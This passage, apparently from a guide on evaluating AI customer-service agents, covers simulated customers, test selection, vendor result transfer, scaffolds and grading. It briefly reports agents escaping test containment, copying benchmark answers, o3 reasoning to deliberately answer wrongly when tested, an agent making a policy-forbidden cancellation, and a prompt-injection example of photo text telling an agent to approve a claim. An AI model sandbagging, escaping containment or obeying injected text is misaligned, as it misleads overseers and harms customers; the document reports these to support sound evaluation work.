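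An agent can pass every subtask test and still fail the whole task. In a subtask test, the tester supplies a correct input, while in a real run the input comes from the previous step. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and takes a wrong action, even though no component appears to have failed by itself. The refund agent could go wrong in the same way if the order database returned the list price of an item bought with a voucher. The agent could then calculate and pay exactly that amount, which would be too much. Subtask tests also tend to leave out the decision to stop, ask a question or hand the case over.

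An end-to-end test runs the agent from the customer's first message to the final reply, in a copy of the retailer's systems with a stand-in for the payment service. The tester has to reset the copy before each run, or an order refunded in one run will look already refunded in the next. Building the copy takes far more work than writing subtask tests, and it is only as realistic as its stand-ins. If the fake payment service never times out, for instance, the test can't show whether the agent would pay twice after a timeout.

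The copy must also be cut off from live systems. Pan, Hong and Xie cite cybersecurity evaluations from 2026, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, in which agents got past their containment or used open network paths and affected real systems. Those evaluations ran with reduced safeguards, but a refund agent could do harm in a test without any hacking. If the copy still contains the live payment key, the agent will pay out real money, and if it contains real email addresses, the agent will email customers about refunds that don't exist. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend isolated test environments that block network access except to a list of permitted destinations, and a switch that stops the agent.

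### Simulated customers

An end-to-end test needs someone to play the customer, because each customer message depends on the agent's previous reply. Testers often give this part to another language model, with instructions about what the customer wants and knows. Simulated customers are cheap and available at any hour, but several studies have found that they differ from real ones in ways that change the results.

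*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench. The same agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. A tester using the most favourable simulator would have seen about 22 failures per hundred tasks, compared with 36 with people.

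The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the relevant details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users in chatbot conversations were also more easily satisfied than real ones and gave much more positive feedback.

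The people in the tau-bench study were paid participants, not real customers. Most were English speakers in the United States, and they followed a script with none of their own money at stake. Some may have caused the agent to fail by misreading the instructions. The 14-point gap is good evidence that testing with simulators can overstate an agent's performance, but the retailer can't use it to predict how large the gap would be with its own customers.

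Simulated customers can also understate an agent's success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o on tau-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the rates for individual tasks matched much less well. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

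Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because a task that fails five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth attempt. But chance doesn't readily explain why the moderately difficult tasks went worse, so the retailer can't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed margin. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation was less accurate at predicting its results with the first group. If the retailer tests with only one style of simulated customer, it could miss failures that mainly affect one group of real customers.

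Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to imitate users did not close the gap between simulated and real users. In a small trial, they also rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score for resemblance to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

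They still consider simulators useful for fast, broad comparisons, and recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each area and includes easy and hard cases. If the same version of the agent comes out ahead with people, the retailer can have more confidence in the larger simulated test. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) gives some support for this use of simulators, citing research by Kirk and colleagues that found similar trends in people and their simulated twins. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank compares simulated conversations with real ones, screens changes to its customer-service agents in simulation, and then confirms the benefits in live comparisons. The retailer should recruit people from outside the refund department for its human check, because employees who know the policy would tend to give the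 agent exactly the facts it needs.

### Choosing tests under a budget

Running hundreds of conversations after every change to the agent quickly gets expensive. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) studied how well a small selection of tests can stand in for a full set. Using published results for ten agent benchmarks, they compared 14 ways of choosing tasks without running the agent first. They judged each method by how closely the agent's success rate on the selected tasks matched its rate on the whole benchmark, and by how many failures those tasks exposed.

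Category partition usually gave the best estimate of the success rate. It groups tasks by features known in advance, such as type, length and whether they contain an error message, and takes one task from each group in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, using it to select 100 tasks reduced the cost of testing an agent built on GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47. The estimated success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the rate on all 500 tasks. Random selection also did well, with a typical error of 3.3 points across the 13 agents tested on that benchmark, compared with 1.8 for category partition.

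Having a language model rate each task's difficulty on several factors, and then running the hardest tasks, worked better for finding failures. With GPT 5.2 Codex, 53 of the 100 tasks chosen this way exposed a failure, compared with about 27 of 100 random ones. However, estimates of the success rate from these tasks were typically off by 25.8 points, because so many of the tasks were hard. The retailer therefore needs one set of tasks for measuring the success rate and another for finding failures. It should choose some of the second set by how much harm a failure would cause, since a case that could end in a refund to an impostor may look easy.

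The results were weaker on the benchmark closest to the retailer's work. With ten of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, category partition had a typical error of 13 points, compared with about 11 for random selection. On a set of competitive programming problems, the errors were 13.8 points for category partition and 4.2 for random selection. One likely reason is that picking from each group in turn gives a group with one task as much weight as a group with fifty. Asgari and colleagues did not reweight the results, but the retailer could do so using the shares in its operational profile. The reported errors also measure only the distance from the full benchmark's score. If the retailer's full test set doesn't resemble its real requests, even a selection that matches the full set's score exactly would give the wrong answer.

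### Situations that nobody listed

One objection is that the profile may leave out the most damaging situations. A sample of last year's requests would not include, for example, a courier going bankrupt with 3,000 parcels in its vans, or a supplier recalling a product after the retailer has already refunded half the people who bought it.

The retailer can at least estimate how often such requests arise, with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is roughly the share of requests in the sample that are the only one of their kind. If ten of the 2,000 labelled requests were one of a kind, about 0.5% of future requests, or 50 a month, should be of kinds not in the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the employees sort requests into kinds. It also assumes that next year resembles last year, so it would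 not have accounted for the bankruptcy.

Deployers can also stress-test an agent. In an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI, the Australian Government requires agencies to test AI agents against unexpected inputs or scenarios. Pan, Hong and Xie describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: running many more tasks than normal use would produce, feeding the agent faulty or hostile inputs, and disturbing its environment. For the refund agent, a hostile input might be a photo of a broken vase with text telling the agent to approve the claim. To disturb the environment, testers could have the payment service report a timeout after the money has already gone out, and see whether the agent pays again.

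Such tests can reveal faults that ordinary cases would take months to expose, and they let the retailer check whether its staff would notice a double payment and stop the next one. But they can't supply a failure rate. If the agent fails in 12 of 40 invented emergencies, the retailer can't use that 30% to predict how often it will fail in practice, because nobody knows how often those emergencies will happen. Even an agent that passes all 40 may fail the next one. Pan, Hong and Xie similarly argue that mechanisms identified by studying constructed faults need to be confirmed in records of actual use before they can support estimates of failure rates.

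The retailer can, however, test how the agent responds to unfamiliar requests in general. It could write cases that fit no category in its profile and count a run as a success if the agent passes the case to an employee without paying or promising anything. Employees could easily handle 50 such requests a month, but only if the agent recognises them as unfamiliar. The overconfidence that Rabanser and colleagues measured on tau-bench is a good reason to check that the agent does so before relying on it.

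## Why a developer's results may not hold locally

If a vendor reports a 94% success rate, that figure describes past runs on the vendor's tasks and may not apply to a customer's future runs on its own tasks. Researchers call the soundness of generalising from one to the other external validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines it as whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which an organisation will use the system. A result that extends in this way is said to transfer.

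The vendor's 94% will hold for the retailer only if six conditions are met. The retailer's requests must be of the same kinds as the vendor's test tasks, in the same proportions, and the agent must succeed equally often on each kind in both places. The retailer must use the same model, scaffold, tools and settings. Both companies must define success the same way, and the vendor must be selling the version it tested. Finally, the agent must not have done better or worse in the test because it had seen the tasks before or recognised that it was being tested.

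If one of these premises is false, the vendor's figure may be too high or too low. A retailer whose customers send simpler requests than the vendor's test tasks would do better than 94%.

### Correcting for a different mix

If the vendor breaks its results down by kind, a deployer can correct for a difference in the mix of tasks with the same weighted sum that the retailer used for its own 400 test cases:

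local success rate = sum over all kinds of (local share of the kind × success rate within the kind)

When the success rates come from the vendor's test, the sum is valid only if the vendor tested every kind of request the retailer receives and the agent would succeed as often on each kind at the retailer as it did in the test.

Suppose the vendor provides the breakdown in this table (with a fresh set of invented numbers).

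| Kind of request | Success rate in the vendor's test | Share of the vendor's test | Share of the retailer's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status and address changes | 98% | 70% | 40% |
| Refunds that policy settles | 90% | 25% | 45% |
| Disputed refunds | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Overall success rate | | 94.1% | 88.7% |

With the vendor's mix of requests, the overall success rate is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.941. With the retailer's mix, it is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.887. Out of 10,000 requests a month, the agent would fail on 1,130 instead of 590, nearly twice as many, even though its success rate on each kind of request is what the vendor claimed.

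Now suppose that the vendor tested refunds under a policy with a single 30-day return period. The retailer allows 30 days for clothes and 14 for electronics, takes no returns of clearance items and extends the period for Christmas presents. If these rules cut the agent's success rate on ordinary refunds from 90% to 80%, the overall rate drops to 84.2%, or 1,580 failures a month. The difference in mix accounts for 5.4 points of the fall and the harder rules for 4.5. The retailer could work out the 5.4 points by reweighting the results in the vendor's table, but it would have to run the agent on its own refunds to find the other 4.5.

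The mix of tasks within a broad category can also differ between the vendor's test and the retailer's work. The vendor's 90% success rate on ordinary refunds might average 95% on full refunds and 70% on partial ones, with four full refunds for every partial one. If half of the retailer's ordinary refunds are partial, the agent would succeed on only 82.5% of them, even though it is no worse at either type. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each. In a test of 500 tasks, the vendor's 5% share of disputed refunds would be only 25 cases, and dividing those into lost parcels, damaged items and impostors would leave about eight of each.

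### How much success varies with the tasks

A competition for agents that diagnose industrial equipment provides some evidence of how far results can shift when the tasks change. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams configured the agents, which all ran on the LLaMA-3-70B model. During development, teams received scores on 11 public scenarios and could submit up to 50 times. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios with kinds of equipment not covered by the public ones.

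On the planning track, where teams changed how the agent divided a job into steps, the average score fell from 54.0 out of 100 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones. On the execution track, where teams changed how the agent carried out a fixed plan, the average hardly changed, but the teams' ranking did. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team that led on the public scenarios fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams that had scored 45.5 rose to 63.6.

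These samples are small. Each of the 11 scenarios is worth about nine points, and only 13 teams had hidden execution scores. In the planning track, which had 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69, so public results there did give some indication of hidden results.

Some of the fall in planning scores may also come from choosing each team's best attempt. An agent that solves half of all scenarios has about an 11% chance of solving at least eight out of 11 by luck. Over ten independent attempts, it has about a 70% chance of doing so at least once. A vendor can produce the same effect without meaning to mislead, by trying dozens of prompts on one test set and publishing the best result.

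*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects further examples. In the PHMForge tests, the success rate was 84.1% on problems with bearings but 42.7% on problems with motors, although the scenarios had the same format. Rewriting the questions in the vague style of a machine operator cut the success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. A vendor's table with one row for "equipment diagnosis" would show neither difference, and a row for "refunds" could be just as uninformative. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks based on companies' actual requirements, scores varied similarly between lines of work, from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

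*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of six agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Agents that rank high on one benchmark therefore tend to rank high on another, but for some pairs of benchmarks the tendency is weak.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose judging agents by what they call predictive validity, which is how well an agent's rank on one set of tasks predicts its rank on others. They suggest measuring it with held-out scenarios from the same benchmark, with different equipment (such as hydraulic pumps instead of chillers), and with reworded questions. They would accept that the problem they describe is not serious if the correlations were mostly 0.85 or higher.

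They have not yet run this study. Theirs is a position paper, much of its evidence comes from unpublished reports on a single industrial benchmark, and they have no data connecting benchmark rankings with results in actual use. They regard the execution correlation of −0.13 as only suggestive, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The evidence shows that success within a broad category can vary a great deal, but the retailer can't use it to predict how much its own results will differ from the vendor's.

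### The same model in another scaffold

The scaffold can change a score as much as the tasks do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. It scores agents by how many actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, reports results with two scaffolds. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

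The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match.

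| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The better scaffold, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper at every setting. The model did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

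*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already explained how such a gap can arise, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from settings that favour its models, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

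A refund agent could have a similar fault. If the retailer's scaffold drops old messages, the agent may lose the order number the customer gave at the start of a long dispute. The vendor's test would not have shown this if its conversations were short or its scaffold kept every message.

The choice of scaffold probably matters less for most tasks than for puzzle games, which depend heavily on remembering earlier moves. On the business tasks in *AlphaEval*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, a difference that would still matter to the retailer. Tools can matter even more. In the PHMForge tests, withholding the specialised tools cut the completion rate from 80.8% to 25%. The retailer should therefore check that its order database gives the agent everything that the vendor's test database did.

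Buyers can also go wrong by comparing scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. A retailer comparing two vendors' brochures could easily make the same mistake.

### What the developer counted as success

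Hospitals ran into this problem with a conventional prediction program years before anyone was selling AI agents. Epic Systems, which sells software to US hospitals, developed a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs and kill. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model raised an alert for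 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces much of the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, but hospitals want earlier warnings that also cover the cases clinicians miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts issued after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients or health systems.

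The patients and the hospital also differed from those in Epic's tests, so definitions may not explain the whole gap. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the original model's results in external studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The next version of the model did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, found values between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had given values between 0.83 and 0.86. The developer's results held up reasonably well this time, after Epic had addressed earlier criticisms of its method and each site had tuned the model on its own records.

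However, the right alert threshold differed between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set it at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, depending on the site. Likewise, if the retailer's agent passes a claim to an employee when a risk score exceeds a limit, the retailer should set that limit using its own cases rather than copy the vendor's.

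The result also depends on what the developer counts. At the University of Michigan, the new model's area under the curve was 0.82 per hospital encounter but 0.72 per prediction. A vendor of refund agents could count correct replies, while the retailer cares about resolved requests. Since one wrong reply can leave a four-reply request unresolved, the percentage of correct replies would usually be higher than the percentage of resolved requests.

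The same kind of gap exists for AI agents that write software. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite research in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Separately, a faulty grader can misapply even an agreed definition of success.

### Leaked answers, new versions and agents that notice tests

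A test score is a weaker guide to how an agent will do on new tasks if the agent had access to the answers. This problem, called contamination, can occur because the tasks and solutions were in the model's training data or because the agent found them while taking the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which web-browsing agents opened the online dataset that contained the benchmark's answers and coding agents looked up the finished fix in a project's later history.

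Leaked solutions and weak tests can greatly inflate an agent's benchmark score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2024 re-analysis of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, in which one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after they corrected for both problems. That agent is now very old, but newer ones also copy answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks, most of them generated with Claude Opus 4.8. To check the audit's automatic detector, the researchers labelled 53 runs on science questions by hand. The agent had copied the answer from a source in 38 of them and worked it out in only 12. All 53 runs came from one benchmark, so they don't show how common copying is in general.

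Contamination is a reason for the retailer to distrust high scores on public customer-service benchmarks. The tasks in tau-bench have been public since 2024, so a model trained later may have seen them. The retailer's own past requests are a safer test because they have never been public, but they remain so only if the contract bars the vendor and the developer from training on them.

A test result can go out of date through contamination or because the product changes after the test. In August 2025, for example, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version of its sepsis model while more than 100 still used the original. Across the four health systems in the 2026 study, the original's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, well below the new version's. A hospital that read about the new version's favourable results without checking which version it had could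 have been badly misled.

Changes to an AI agent can be harder to notice, because a vendor may rewrite the agent's instructions overnight or a developer may update a model without changing its name. Even a better model can make a particular agent worse. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that developers' later training of their models has made open-source scaffolds perform worse. The retailer therefore needs to know which version the 94% refers to and have a plan for testing again when the version changes.

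An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In one case from Schoen and colleagues, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would be penalised, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Deliberate underperformance would make an agent look less capable than it is, which mainly matters to people who assess dangerous capabilities. A retailer has more reason to worry about an agent that checks customers' identities carefully during a test but takes shortcuts once it is live.

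These examples come from assessments of what models can do, and they don't show how often such behaviour occurs or whether it affects customer service at all. As an easy precaution, the retailer can make its test data look ordinary, because a customer called Test User with order number 12345 makes it obvious that the case is a test. It can also compare the records of test runs with those of live cases later, to see whether the agent skips checks that it made in testing.

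### What a deployer can still take from the developer

Despite these problems, developers' results are still worth considering, because testing is expensive and developers can afford far more of it than deployers can. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent project, spent about $40,000 on more than 21,000 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Few deployers would attempt testing on that scale. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, only a few teams had their own benchmarks, and even they had mostly assembled them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

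Developers may also be better at testing than deployers. A deployer that tried GPT-5.6 Sol with a scaffold that discarded its reasoning might have rejected a capable model. Badly written tasks can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues examined records from tau-bench's airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. If researchers can make such mistakes in a widely used benchmark, a retailer writing its first test cases probably will too. If its results differ greatly from the vendor's, the retailer should check its own test before blaming the agent.

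Some results concern behaviour that depends mainly on the model rather than the customer, such as whether it follows the company's instructions when a user tells it to ignore them, whether it obeys text hidden in a photograph, and how well it understands Spanish. A developer can test these with thousands of cases, and it would be wasteful for every customer to repeat the work. Shavit and colleagues had this division of labour in mind when they asked which tests the developer should run for everyone. The retailer can reuse such results and focus its own testing on how the behaviour affects its systems, such as whether hidden text in a photo can trigger a payment.

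Deployers can rely more on a developer's bad results than on its good ones. If the developer reports that its model often gives in to insistent customers, a retailer using the model should expect the same until its own tests show otherwise, because the weakness has already appeared under conditions the developer chose. If the developer found no such weakness, the retailer has less assurance, because its customers may find an approach the developer didn't try.

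Rankings may also hold up better than scores when the setting changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used agents' results on a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict their scores on the whole benchmark and their ranks among the other agents. It covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under all conditions. The score predictions were less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions, 65% for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, and 54% when the prediction had to cover a random fifth of the agents. Even with unfamiliar scaffolds, the method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

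If a new setting makes the tasks harder for all agents by roughly the same amount, their scores fall but their ranking stays the same. A buyer who only wants to know which of two agents is better can then still use the benchmark, even though its percentages are wrong for the new setting.

This reasoning fails when the agents have different strengths. Suppose the vendor's agent succeeds on 98% of simple requests, 90% of ordinary refunds and 60% of disputes, while a competitor succeeds on 95%, 90% and 85%. The vendor's agent has the higher overall success rate on the vendor's mix of tasks (94.1% to 93.3%), but the competitor has the higher rate on the retailer's mix (91.3% to 88.7%). Each agent is as good at each type of task as before, but the ranking reverses because disputes make up three times as large a share of the retailer's tasks.

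Ndzomga also tested transfer from part of a benchmark to the whole of it, which is much easier than transfer from a benchmark to a company. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between different benchmarks are probably a better guide to how well results will carry over to a company. The sepsis study is more encouraging because the new model beat the old one at all four health systems, although both models' results varied widely. The retailer can reasonably use published rankings to choose two or three agents for a trial, particularly if the benchmark involves similar work and one agent leads by a wide margin. It shouldn't use them to decide between two agents one point apart.

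### What to ask the vendor to disclose

Since each premise can fail separately, the retailer can organise its questions to the vendor around them.

| Premise | What the retailer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Same mix of tasks | Numbers of tasks, runs and successes for each kind of request |
| Same success rate within each kind | The refund policy in the test, some sample tasks, and results from customers with similar rules |
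| Same configuration | The model, scaffold, tools and reasoning setting, and whether the retailer will get the same ones |
| Same definition of success | The written criterion, the unit (reply, conversation or request), and how the vendor counted cases that the agent passed to a person |
| Same version | Exact version identifiers, the date of the test, and advance notice of changes |
| No special behaviour under test | Whether the tasks were public before the model's training ended, how many configurations the vendor tried on them, and full records of a sample of runs |

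Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want developers to declare more of an agent's configuration than the name of the model, including how the system organises its work, whether extended reasoning is on, how it retrieves documents, how tightly its instructions constrain it, and what checks its output. They also want developers to report how much results vary between repeated runs. In one experiment they cite, changing only the way the agent organised its work raised the success rate from 43.2% to 55.5%, so a developer who names only the model leaves out important information.

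Ndzomga recommends publishing results in a single file with a row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. If the vendor adds the kind of request to each row, the retailer can reweight the results itself, split a broad category where its own mix of requests differs from the vendor's, and see whether failures are concentrated in the cases it cares about. If the test conversations belong to other customers, the vendor can remove their text and still supply the file, because the calculation needs only the labels and outcomes.

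The vendor may refuse even this, or may never have kept the data. The retailer can then ask to run the agent on its own requests before signing, in the configuration it would receive. This trial would settle most of the questions in the table without the vendor's help. It can't show how the agent will behave after the next update, so the retailer also needs a contract that requires the vendor to give advance notice of updates.

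## Deciding whether a run succeeded

When the retailer tests the agent on its own requests, a grader has to decide which runs succeeded. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $60 kettle. The agent finds the order, confirms that the kettle was returned in time and refunds $60 to the original card, but never checks who the customer is. A program that compares the database with the expected result would pass this run because the amount, the card and the order status are all correct, even though the run fails under the retailer's definition of success.

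Such runs may be fairly common. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks in tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench. They found that 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to data violated the airline's policy, even when the database ended up in the correct state.

### Programs, people and AI judges

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
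|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final state | Wrong amounts, missing changes, changes to the wrong order | Skipped steps, false promises, correct results that the answer key leaves out | Almost nothing per run, but somebody has to write the answer key |
| Person with a written rubric | Skipped steps, false promises, poor judgement in unusual cases | Details in long records, and points on which the rubric is vague | Several minutes per run |
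| AI model used as a judge | Conversations that plainly go wrong | Forbidden actions behind a polite conversation | Often less than a cent per run |

The answer key for a final-state check describes how the database should look after each case. It has to include every acceptable result, such as both a card refund and store credit if customers may choose between them. The check should also confirm that nothing else changed, such as the customer's other orders.

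A program can check steps as well as results. In the kettle example, it could search the record to confirm that an identity check succeeded before the payment was made. But a program can only apply rules that somebody has written as code, and it is hard to write a rule that recognises every misleading promise.

A person can recognise such a promise, but reading the runs takes time. If the retailer ran its 400 test cases five times each and an employee needed five minutes per run, grading would take about 167 hours. In Im's study, an AI judge given the policy document graded 2,160 runs for $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent each.

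### Four graders on the same runs

Im used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it to handle 90 airline and retail tasks. Four graders scored every run: tau2-bench's final-state check, an AI judge that read the conversation and tool calls, the same judge given the policy document as well, and a simple rule. The rule checks only whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one. Two people also labelled 120 of the runs without knowing the graders' verdicts.

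The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run twice, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of runs. When they disagreed, the judge was usually wrong, according to the human labels. The percentages in the table are estimates for all 2,160 runs and concern whether the agent handled the request correctly.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
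|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 |
| AI judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 |

In one of the runs with a forbidden change, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed the run.

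GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes when it had no policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect. The retailer therefore can't assume that a newer model or a longer prompt will make its judge accurate.

The simple rule passes any run in which a change was due and the agent made one, even if the amount was wrong, so it would pass the kettle refund too. None of the four graders did better than always answering "yes" when judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a separate check on the record. This is easy for "verify the customer before paying" and much harder for "accept reasonable evidence of damage".

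The evidence is limited, because Im was one of the two annotators, the other worked for the same organisation, and there were only 11 forbidden changes. Even so, the results are a good reason to combine graders. The retailer could use programs to check the final state and required steps, and an AI judge to check what the agent tells customers. Employees could then read a random sample of runs, plus those on which the graders disagree.

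### Faulty answer keys

Grading programs also make mistakes, because people write their answer keys. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In seven of the ten, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could complete without the relevant ability, or could not complete even with it. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any of the tasks.

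On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The retailer's test could have the same flaw, because an agent that crashed at the first message would pay nobody and so pass all 40 impostor cases. The grader should also check that the agent refused the request or handed it to an employee.

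Other errors make good agents fail. Cuadron and colleagues found faults in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues independently counted 25. Of these 25, nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that almost every agent failed, so their method was better suited to finding answer keys that wrongly fail good runs than keys that wrongly pass bad ones.

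Scoring software can also give wrong results when the answer key is correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports an example involving tau-bench. The benchmark's scoring function finds the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution, and it leaves the database in that state. Chen's own software then graded the run from this database, so it checked the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. It reported a 94.3% success rate over 4,320 runs. After Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent came first. The fault doesn't affect tau-bench's own software, which bases its verdict on a record made before the reset.

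Chen checks graders with runs whose correct verdict is known in advance. The grader should fail a run that achieves nothing and a run in which the agent says the right words without making the changes. It should pass the reference solution and an answer with an acceptable alternative spelling. The retailer can do the same with a few refunds, and should add a run in which the agent issues the correct refund without checking the customer's identity, which the grader should fail.

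### How to score cheating

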